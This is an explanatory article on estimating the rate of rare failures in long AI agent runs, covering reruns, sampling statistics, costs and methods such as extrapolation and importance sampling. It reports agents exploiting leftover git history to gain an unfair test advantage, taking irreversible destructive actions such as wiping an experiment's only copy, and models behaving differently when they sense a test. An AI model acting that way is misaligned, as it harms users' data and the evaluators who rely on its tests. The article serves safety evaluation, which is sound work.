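# Rare failures in long AI agent runs that cannot be cheaply repeated

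## What does it mean to rerun an AI system, and how does that expose rare failures?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Developers test both before release, but ordinary testing can easily miss a rare failure, which is a harmful or forbidden outcome that is very improbable in any one attempt. To find such failures, developers usually return the system to its starting state and run it again, thousands of times if necessary. This works well for single responses but much less well for an agent that works for hours on live systems. How much less well depends on exactly what has to be repeated.

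Suppose a company's billing software has begun to charge some customers twice, and the company assigns a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads source files, runs tests, queries the customer database, asks an engineer a question in the company's chat and releases a corrected version. The job takes 400 steps over ten hours. A step is one action and the response it receives, such as a command and its output. The environment is everything the agent acts on and reads from, which here includes the files, the database, the chat and the engineer. A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish (research papers also use "rollout" or "episode"). Its trajectory is the sequence of model outputs, actions and environment responses.

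A surrounding program passes the model's commands to the computer and feeds the results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program the agent harness, and treats the model and harness together as the system being tested. The same guide separates the record of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Records still matter because they can reveal patterns of behaviour and kinds of failure that an average pass rate doesn't show. The UK's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 records from its own tests to look for these.

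### Why a single response is easy to repeat

The simplest use of a model, in which a person types a prompt and gets one answer, is easier to rerun than the billing job. Anyone who has the prompt and the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, can load them on a hundred machines and test a hundred identical copies. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Different draws give different answers to the same prompt, and a failure may result from an unlikely sequence of draws. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore defines the quantity of interest as the probability of failure across the continuations that the model might produce for a fixed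 prompt. Producing an answer doesn't change the weights, so earlier trials don't affect later ones.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small Google model, by running each prompt many times. The estimated failure probability was near zero with few samples per prompt, then rose with more samples and stabilised only after a moderate number. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens, changed the mix of failures but never eliminated them. The researchers also checked that each answer was newly generated, because a stored answer returned a hundred times is still one observation. The results are consistent with small samples being right on average. When failures are rare, most small samples contain none and a few contain too many, so a tester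 who draws one small sample will usually underestimate the risk.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made this ease of repetition part of a wider case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. In a passage quoted by Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they write that researchers can run many experiments on an AI and try it in a variety of simulated environments. "Each time the AI's 'memories' can be reset, making the experiments perfectly reproducible", and the AI cannot adapt to the experimenters as human subjects in psychology can. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic about AI risk, objects that a system that keeps learning changes with everything it reads, so researchers who repeat an experiment are testing a different system. He grants that current language models do not keep learning in this way.

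The objection is much weaker for any system whose weights can be saved, because each experiment can start from a fresh copy and include the learning. It regains some force after release, because a system that has learned for a month in use is no longer the one the researchers tested. For agents, though, the bigger problem is repeating the environment. Pope and Belrose had in mind simulated environments, which the experimenter builds and can rebuild much more easily than a company's live database.

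Someone testing a chatbot can collect 1,250 answers to one prompt in an afternoon without harming anybody. Medical researchers can't repeat a test this way, because no two patients are alike, nobody can return a patient to the state before the dose, and the event under study is an injury. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, investigators planning a safety study of this inhaled painkiller thought it feasible to recruit 1,250 patients in two years. If none of them had suffered liver trouble, the investigators could have concluded, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases in such a population, so they added a comparison group of similar size to help judge any excess. Aircraft tests are also hard to repeat, because every flight wears the airframe and takes up a crew's time, and the failure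 that engineers are looking for may destroy the aircraft.

### How many runs it takes

Let *p* be the probability that one run ends in failure. A run then passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a failure has probability *p* = 1 in 100,000 per run, a thousand runs have about a 1% chance of producing it at least once. A hundred thousand runs have a 63% chance, because some batches of that size contain two or three failures and others contain none. To find the number of runs needed for a 95% chance, one sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p*, *n* is close to 3/*p*, or about 300,000 runs here.

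The same equation also gives an upper bound on *p* when no run fails. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for a study of *n* independent patients with no adverse events. The bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no events would be a small probability α, which works out to 1 − α^(1/*n*). With α at 0.05, this is roughly 3/*n*, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. So 300,000 runs without a failure put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on *p*. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, at least 95 in 100 such series of runs would have included a failure. The bound never reaches zero, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* similarly warns that a drug isn't free of an adverse event just because nobody has seen it.

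A structural engineering simulation provides a check on the formula at almost the same probability. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) simulated a structure that fails about 1.5 times in 100,000 and repeated the ordinary sampling experiment 30 times at each of several sample sizes.

| Samples per experiment | Experiments with no failure, by the formula | Experiments with no failure, observed |
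|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94% | 96.7% |
| 16,000 | 79% | 70.0% |
| 256,000 | 2% | 0% |

With only 30 repetitions, gaps of this size are what chance would produce.

Tests of AI systems are often too small to reveal rare failures. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models respond when a tool breaks, the experimenters made the tool fail at random at preset rates. At the three lowest rates (1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000), they allowed 50 trials for each of 90 combinations of model and condition, and none recorded a failure. Someone who did not know the rates could have concluded from 50 trials without a failure only that the tool failed less than about 6% of the time, which is sixty times the highest of these rates. Even all 4,500 trials together should have produced only 2.4 failures on average, and if the draws were independent, they had about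 a one in eleven chance of producing none.

Some failures are so rare that finding them through repeated runs is impractical even when each run is a single response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion would still occur many times. By the 3/*p* rule, a tester would need about three billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

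The formula also depends on conditions that a tester can break without noticing. The runs must be independent. If several fail because the test computer ran short of memory, Anthropic points out, they share a cause and do not count as separate evidence. The checker must also recognise failures. If it catches only half of them, the effective *p* halves and the number of runs needed doubles. Checkers can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After the testers repaired such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Finally, the bound covers only the inputs tested, so 300,000 clean answers to one prompt are weak evidence about a different prompt.

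### What a rerun has to copy

For the billing agent, two files are not enough. A faithful rerun needs:

- the model, with the same weights and the same harness;
- its context, meaning all the text in front of the model when it chooses an action, including its instructions, the history of the run and any notes it kept from earlier work;
- the environment's state, down to the database rows and the installed programs, and including whatever other agents and people are doing at the time;
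- the conditions under which chance operates, such as the temperature, the source of random numbers and the timing of responses.

A saved copy of the environment's state, from which several runs can continue, is a snapshot.

The state that a rerun must reproduce includes the machine. Anthropic gave coding agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a standard programming test, with ten samples of each problem. Scores rose steadily with memory, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. Work on another test suggested that memory matters because some models by default write the mathematics they need from scratch while others do not, and the available resources determine which approach succeeds. An effect of that size barely changes an average score, but memory could determine whether a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears at all, if that failure occurs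 only when memory runs short.

Restoring the listed items also doesn't help if the first run leaves something behind that the second can find. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the git history (the log of changes to a code base) left by earlier trials. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. For a test on a rented computer, that means deleting the computer's contents and loading them again. In the billing case, the first run has changed the software, the engineer remembers the question, and some customers may have received an apology by email. Sending the email is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can fully undo its effects.

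### Four kinds of rerun

Suppose the billing run went wrong at step 312. The agent mistook a table of customer records for leftover test data and deleted the table, which had no backup. The company wants to rerun the job to understand the failure. It could do so in four ways, each suited to a different question.

An **exact replay** reproduces the same trajectory, action for action. It requires a record of every response from the environment and of either every random draw or every output the draws produced. Engineers can use it to establish what happened. They can stop at step 311, look at what the agent had read by then, and check whether the record is complete. They cannot use it to learn how often the agent would make the deletion, because every exact replay ends the same way, and even ten thousand of them amount to one observation.

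A **statistical rerun** starts the agent again from the same conditions and lets random factors vary. Repeating it measures how often the whole job ends in a deletion. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* describes this kind of repetition. The company would have to restore the entire starting state each time and let the agent work through the task again, which costs more for longer runs.

**Prefix resampling** gives the model the saved record of steps 1 to 311 and samples action 312 many times. The sampled commands don't need to be executed, so the method takes few resources and leaves the database unchanged. If 200 of 1,000 samples contain the deletion, the model had roughly a one-in-five chance of deleting the table given that history. The method doesn't measure how often a run reaches such a history, which matters when the failure is path-dependent, meaning it occurs only after a particular combination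 of earlier events in the same run. That combination might be a misleading table name and an ambiguous reply from the engineer at step 140. If one run in 20,000 reaches that point, and the model then deletes the table one time in five, the failure rate for the whole job is 1 in 100,000, but resampling from the saved record would estimate only the one-in-five rate.

A **simulated rerun** sends the agent through the job in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions do not affect outside systems. The company can load a copy of the database, but it needs substitutes for whatever it cannot copy, especially people. Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the user. The company can repeat the run as often as its budget allows and measure how often the agent deletes the table in the sandbox. Whether that rate holds for the real system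 depends on fidelity, which is how closely the sandbox matches the real environment in the respects that affect the agent's behaviour. One such respect is whether the environment looks like a test, because a model that behaves differently when it believes it is being tested will fail at a different rate. That belief, correct or not, is called evaluation awareness. Smaller mismatches can also matter. If the real engineer took forty minutes to answer the question at step 140 and the stand-in answers within two seconds, the agent may spend those forty minutes of work differently and never open the table.

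## How does a longer task change the number and cost of the runs needed?

If the billing agent could choose among ten reasonable commands at each of its 400 steps, the job would have 10^400 possible trajectories. In general, *b* options at each of *T* steps give *b*^*T* trajectories, so every extra step multiplies the number by *b*. Even with two options per step, a 20-step task has about a million trajectories, and a 400-step task has more than 10^120, of which no tester could run more than a negligible fraction.

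The chance of seeing a failure in *n* runs depends on the probability of failure, not on the number of possible trajectories. It is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the probability that a single run fails. The same formula applies to single responses, which have just as many possibilities. A model that picks one of 100,000 tokens 500 times in a row can write 10^2,500 different answers, but 300,000 samples are usually enough to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

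The number of runs needed to find a failure depends on the total probability of the failing trajectories. Most of the 10^400 trajectories are extremely unlikely, because a model usually gives a few commands much higher probability than the rest. Many of the likely ones differ only in details that don't affect the outcome, such as which of two files the agent reads first. If the agent tends to delete any table whose name looks like test data, a vast number of trajectories fail for the same reason, and the tester needs to see only one of them. But millions of runs will probably miss a deletion that requires one exact sequence of unlikely commands. A longer task can therefore make a failure easier or harder to find, depending on how the failure arises.

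### If every step carries the same risk

In the constant-hazard model, every step has the same small chance *h* of causing the failure, whatever happened before it. A run of *T* steps then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, which is close to *hT* when *hT* is small. A longer run is more likely to fail, so the tester needs fewer runs to observe the failure. The table shows this for a failure with a chance of 1 in 40 million at each step.

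| Steps per run | Chance of failure per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 120 million |
| 400 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 120 million |
| 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120 million |

The total is the same in every row because the tester needs about 3/(*hT*) runs of *T* steps each, or about 3/*h* steps. If all steps cost the same, a long task costs no more to test than a short one, and the tester could replace each ten-hour run with ten one-hour runs.

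*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this model to ordinary failure, where the agent doesn't complete its task. It used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had people and AI agents attempt 170 tasks. They then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord reasoned that a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. If the risk per minute of human time is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so the agent completes a quarter of tasks twice as long and an eighth of tasks three times as long. The model also predicts that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon.

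Later analyses found that the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton fitted success rates with the curve exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *t* is the length of the task and *s* sets the time scale. The risk is constant if κ = 1 and falls over time if κ is lower. The estimates of κ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then dropped the claim that the risk is constant. If the risk of a rare failure fell in the same way, the later hours of a run would add less to the chance of seeing it than the early hours, so long runs would be an inefficient way to look for it.

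*Within-task hazards of AI agents* disputes that reading, because the curves mix changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a constant 7% risk of failure per minute, and half are easy, with a constant 0.07% risk. The average risk across the attempts still running starts at about 3.5% per minute. It falls below 0.1% by minute 100 because almost every attempt at the hard tasks has already failed, even though the risk within each task never changed. Differences between tasks are large. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only repeated runs of the same task can show how risk changes during that task, so a tester would have to rerun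 long tasks many times just to learn which model applies.

### If the failure needs a particular history

Suppose the agent deletes the customer table only if three things have happened earlier in the run: the disk is almost full, the engineer has given an ambiguous answer about old data, and the nightly backup has failed. If these are independent and each happens in 1 run in 50, all three happen in 1 run in 125,000. Even if the agent then always deletes the table, the tester needs about 375,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. A fourth, equally rare and independent condition would raise that to about 19 million.

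None of the three events is rare on its own. In 300 runs, a tester would expect to see each of them about six times, but would have only a 0.24% chance of seeing all three in the same run. The tester could reasonably conclude that the agent copes well with full disks, vague answers and failed backups.

Under this path-dependent model, the tester can't save money by splitting the job into shorter tests. Suppose each precondition is equally likely to arise at any step and persists once it has arisen. Cutting the run from 400 steps to 200 halves each of the three chances to about 1 in 100, so all three occur together in one run in a million. The tester would need 3 million half-length runs, or 600 million steps, compared with 150 million steps at full length. If the backup starts only in the sixth hour, three-hour tests will never produce the failure.

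The figure of 8 in a million is also correct only if the preconditions are independent. A full disk might make the backup fail half the time, and might also lead to a confusing exchange about old data half the time. All three would then occur together in about 1 run in 200, and the tester would need only about 600 runs. To estimate the number of runs needed, the tester therefore has to know how often the preconditions occur together as well as how often each one occurs.

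### How errors cluster in real runs

Agents' mistakes tend to occur together. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs from standard tests: 1,851 of computer use through a terminal (averaging 33 steps), 565 of software repair (28 steps) and 102 of scientific data analysis (10 steps). The longest run had 200 steps. A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was mistaken given the evidence it had then and that led away from any solution. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For software repair and computer use, the researchers also checked labels for every step.

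In the software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If each step depended only on the one before it, the software figures would imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong and that any three consecutive steps have about a 0.8% chance of all being wrong. With independent errors at the same average rate, that chance would be about 0.01%, so a tester who assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of about 70.

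The figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because the runs came from many tasks and several models. A weak model on a hard task makes many mistakes even if they are unconnected, and pooling such runs with easier ones would produce the same pattern, just as pooling tasks can make a constant risk seem to fall. Some separate evidence of causation comes from a language model that read each run and classified every mistake as new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, though a second model often disagreed about individual mistakes. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually.

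Their data also include a few failures like the billing agent's deletion. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test still scored the run as solved. A search of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was running out of context space. Language models checking the runs that the tests scored as solved found between 3 and 14 with an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the model. That count is uncertain and too small to show how the risk changes with run length.

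*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) varied task length directly. It tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 396 tasks grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model was to attempt every task three times with each of two harnesses, and 23,392 of the planned 23,760 runs finished. Each run's score was the weighted share of subtasks the agent completed. The averages below are for the simpler harness.

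| Domain | Shortest tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes, which may explain part of the difference. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

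Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than the constant-hazard model predicts, because one mistake leads to another, but success fell that fast for only two of the ten AI models, Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air. The other eight did better than predicted. These predictions assume that a task of 30 minutes to two hours amounts to four short ones. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so it should complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of the longer ones, but it completed 22.2%. Clustered mistakes wouldn't explain a shortfall anyway, because for a given average error rate, clustering puts the mistakes into fewer runs and leaves more runs with none.

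In the same study, Khanal and colleagues measured "meltdowns", which they describe as a change from coherent work to incoherent behaviour. They counted a run as a meltdown if the agent used at least four different tools in five consecutive calls and the variety of tools had just increased. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, 19% on the longest tasks, compared with 4% on the shortest and 5% on the second-longest group. MiniMax M2.5 reached 13% on the longest tasks, and no other model exceeded 4%. These two models also had the highest scores on the longest tasks, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. The measure therefore probably includes some productive work. It also misses an agent that keeps repeating one command, because that agent uses only one tool.

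Both studies mainly measured common failures, so their patterns may not hold for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Error rates like these would help a tester predict such a failure if it came from a cluster of ordinary mistakes, but would help very little if it came from one improbable choice in a run that was going well.

### What the runs would cost

Suppose again that the failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run, so the tester needs 300,000 runs. At illustrative prices, the test costs $3,000 if each run is a single response costing one cent, and $6 million if each run is a ten-hour agent job costing $20.

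The agent test also takes 3 million hours of running time, or about 340 years for one copy of the agent. Ten thousand copies in parallel would finish in 300 hours, a little under two weeks. Each copy needs its own environment, because agents that shared a database would change one another's data. For the billing job, that means 10,000 databases, 10,000 sets of source files and 10,000 stand-ins for the engineer, all of which cost extra.

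The company may have to pay for testing more than once. If the developers find the deletion during testing and retrain the model, they need another 300,000 clean runs to confirm that the rate has fallen below 1 in 100,000. For the failure with four preconditions, each round of testing would cost about $375 million. Methods that need fewer runs could reduce this cost, but only if their assumptions hold.

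Agent runs can also be very cheap. Khanal and colleagues report that theirs cost 0.4 to 0.5 cents each, so 300,000 would cost at most $1,500. They used inexpensive models and stopped any run that reached 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens, or in which the agent made the same call three times within six steps. These limits control spending, but they also cut off long and unusual runs, where path-dependent failures may be most likely.

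*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives detailed costs for much longer runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures, mostly by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300. The real cost was probably closer to $37,000, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and the harness used those of an older model. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually used $545 to $572 each.

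At $300 a run, 300,000 runs would cost $90 million. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and found that runs on the same problem varied widely in cost and outcome.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
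| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts with Astra at over $220,000, which paid for about 200 completed runs. If a tester had checked all of those runs for some harmful action and found none, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1.5% on the action's average rate. That bound is 1,500 times as high as a rate of 1 in 100,000. These runs were also unusually easy to repeat, because each used closed containers without network access and a program checked the proofs.

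### How few long runs testers make

Testers rarely repeat a long run as many as a hundred times. In late October 2026, each model still got only one attempt per problem in official runs of the Erdős benchmark, according to Epoch AI (2026). For a separate collection of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four runs per problem, each limited to one million output tokens.

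METR makes more runs, but it has few very long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so an eight-hour task usually takes an agent less than eight hours. For each evaluation, METR runs an agent six times on each task, or about 1,000 times in all. The runs should take about a day, but the evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people must check suspicious results.

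If six runs of one task produce no failures, they rule out only failure rates above about 39%, with 95% confidence. Six runs of each of the 31 long tasks make 186 runs, which would rule out average failure rates above about 1.6% if none failed. The small number of tasks is a separate limitation. If only one long task in 100 can produce the failure, a random set of 31 has a 27% chance of including such a task, and if it doesn't, more runs of the same tasks won't reveal the failure.

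METR designed these tasks to measure ability, not to find rare harm, but the shortage of long tasks limits even its measurements of ability. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents already succeed at most of the tasks, and calls for longer ones. METR doesn't report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. Measuring that would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Broken tasks would also distort any search for rare failures. If a fault in the test makes 1 run in 1,000 go wrong, a tester looking for a failure that occurs in 1 run in 100,000 will find about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

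Interrupted runs can also bias the results. When Khanal and colleagues first tried out their test, three models finished the short tasks but reached their daily usage limits before starting the long ones. This raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers switched to paid services and recommend that testers report what share of planned runs finished. Unfinished runs could matter even more in a search for rare failures, because whatever stopped them, such as a full disk or a lost connection, may also contribute to the failure.

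## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them to occur?

Testers who can run the billing job only a few hundred times will almost certainly not see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Statisticians have three ways to estimate its probability without seeing it in ordinary runs. Extrapolation measures how risky many tasks are and extends the pattern to riskier tasks that the test missed. Importance sampling makes the agent fail more often and corrects the estimate for the change. Multilevel splitting saves runs that have come part of the way to a failure and continues each of them many times. These methods can need far fewer runs than simple repetition, but they have other requirements, such as access to the model's probabilities or an environment that the tester can copy partway through a run.

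### Extending the pattern from a small test

Some requests are much more likely than others to make a model misbehave, so a large set of requests will probably contain riskier ones than a small set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast the risk among 90,000 requests from a test of 900. They started from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

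The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every request in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where that fraction is 1/*n*. The score there, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, is the forecast for the riskiest of *n* requests, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

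The straight line fits well if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the extremes of large samples tend towards, so Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest one by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10^−6 probability of producing the failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−5. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 5, so each further tenfold increase should multiply it by 5/6 again, giving about 4.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.5 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce the failure about once in 3,000 attempts.

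The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, with 100 to 1,000 requests in the test, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are worse than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

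In most of these trials, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, which takes a single pass through the model, rather than sampling answers. In a smaller trial, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases in that trial, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

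Agent testers can't use the shortcut, because whether the billing agent deletes a table depends on files and replies that appear only during the run. Extrapolation requires no special environment, because it uses ordinary runs of the unaltered agent, but it needs a great many of them. Running 900 tasks 100 times each would take 90,000 runs, which would cost $1.8 million at $20 a run. The fit also needs ten tasks with a measurable failure rate, and 100 runs of a task rarely reveal a rate far below 1%. If the deletion has a probability of 1 in 100,000 on every task, the 90,000 runs will probably contain at most one failure, which is too few to extrapolate from. The method therefore suits failures that a few kinds of task make much more likely. It also assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues checked it only for increases of up to a thousandfold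 in the number of tasks.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, later used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, instead of only the fixed sentence. They rewrote 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, measured the risk for 30% of the rewrites, and used the results to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but this was a much easier task than forecasting for a group a hundred times as large, because the second group was only about twice the size of the first and a random split leaves versions of nearly every request in both.

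The rewrites also showed that a test set can miss much riskier wordings of the same request. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, but a rewrite with the same meaning had a 19% chance. An agent's next action depends on the whole history of its run, which varies far more than the wording of one question.

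### Making the model fail more often

Importance sampling uses an altered copy of the model that fails more often than the original. If the altered model gives a certain answer 10,000 times as often, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of an appearance. Let *P*(*y*) be the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, let *Q*(*y*) be the altered model's, and let *F*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate from *N* answers of the altered model is

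*p* ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *F*(*y*) × *P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*),

where the sum runs over the *N* answers. The ratio *P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*) is the answer's weight. Suppose the altered model fails one time in ten, and every failing answer has a weight of 1/10,000. A thousand answers then contain about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The original model would have to give 10 million answers to produce 100 failures.

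The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can, but how much a single estimate varies depends on the alteration. Ideally, the alteration would make every failing answer more likely by the same factor. If it makes one kind of failure much more likely but leaves another rare, most samples will miss the rare kind and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally a sample will include it, and its huge weight will make the estimate far too high. Stable-looking weights don't rule this out, because the failures with the largest weights are the least likely to have appeared.

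Angell and colleagues estimated rare failures using activation steering. They ran the model on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between its average internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and added a multiple of that difference to its activations as it wrote. On 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, 1,000 steered answers per request gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found that a single try would miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 random tries. Steering requires examples of the failure, which a tester may not have if the failure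 is very rare.

Iterative Unalignment avoids this by training the altered model towards a substitute goal. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then destroys data, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* suggests training towards the delete command alone, because every such failure includes it. In each round, the altered model writes a batch of outputs, and training pushes it towards the substitute goal while penalising departures from the original model's next-token probabilities. The penalty increases when the importance weights grow too uneven. After 300 rounds, the researchers stop training, draw fresh outputs and reweight them.

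They tested this on 319 events with two older or smaller models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In the largest family of events, the output had to contain a particular token, and the rarest of these events had a probability of about one in a billion. The researchers chose such artificial events because they could calculate the true probabilities from the model's next-token probabilities. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in this family, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. In one group of ten events, with outputs of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples achieved the same modest accuracy as 92 million ordinary ones, with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability.

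The advantage was much smaller for events that required several things to happen. When three words had to appear in a set order, which loosely resembles a path-dependent failure, the best gain was 35-fold, for an event with a probability of about 1 in 800,000. For a three-word event that occurred 2.6 times in 1,000 outputs, the method used about 59 times as much computing as ordinary sampling, because training took far more computing than the method saved on sampling.

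A third alteration, for failures that safety training has made rarer, is to reverse the effect of that training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, asked Qwen3-8B to complete a function that compares two secret codes. A plain equality test can leak information through its running time, so a safe comparison takes equally long whatever the codes are. Fine-tuning on safe examples had made the plain test rarer. The researchers reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the next-token probabilities, and kept going in the same direction until 124 of 1,024 completions failed. From those failures they calculated how quickly the failure rate falls as the model moves back towards its fine-tuned state, and extended that trend to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. They also reweighted the same failures in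 the usual way.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimated failure rates for 41 test targets, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the rates they measured directly. Their method reached failure rates of about 1 in 100,000 with up to roughly 1,000 checked completions. When failures took several forms, extending the trend avoided some large errors that reweighting made, but it relies on the trend staying straight. An early trend line through four hand-picked points came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, which they attribute partly to luck. The method also needs both versions of the model, and there is no obvious direction to follow if no training ever targeted the failure.

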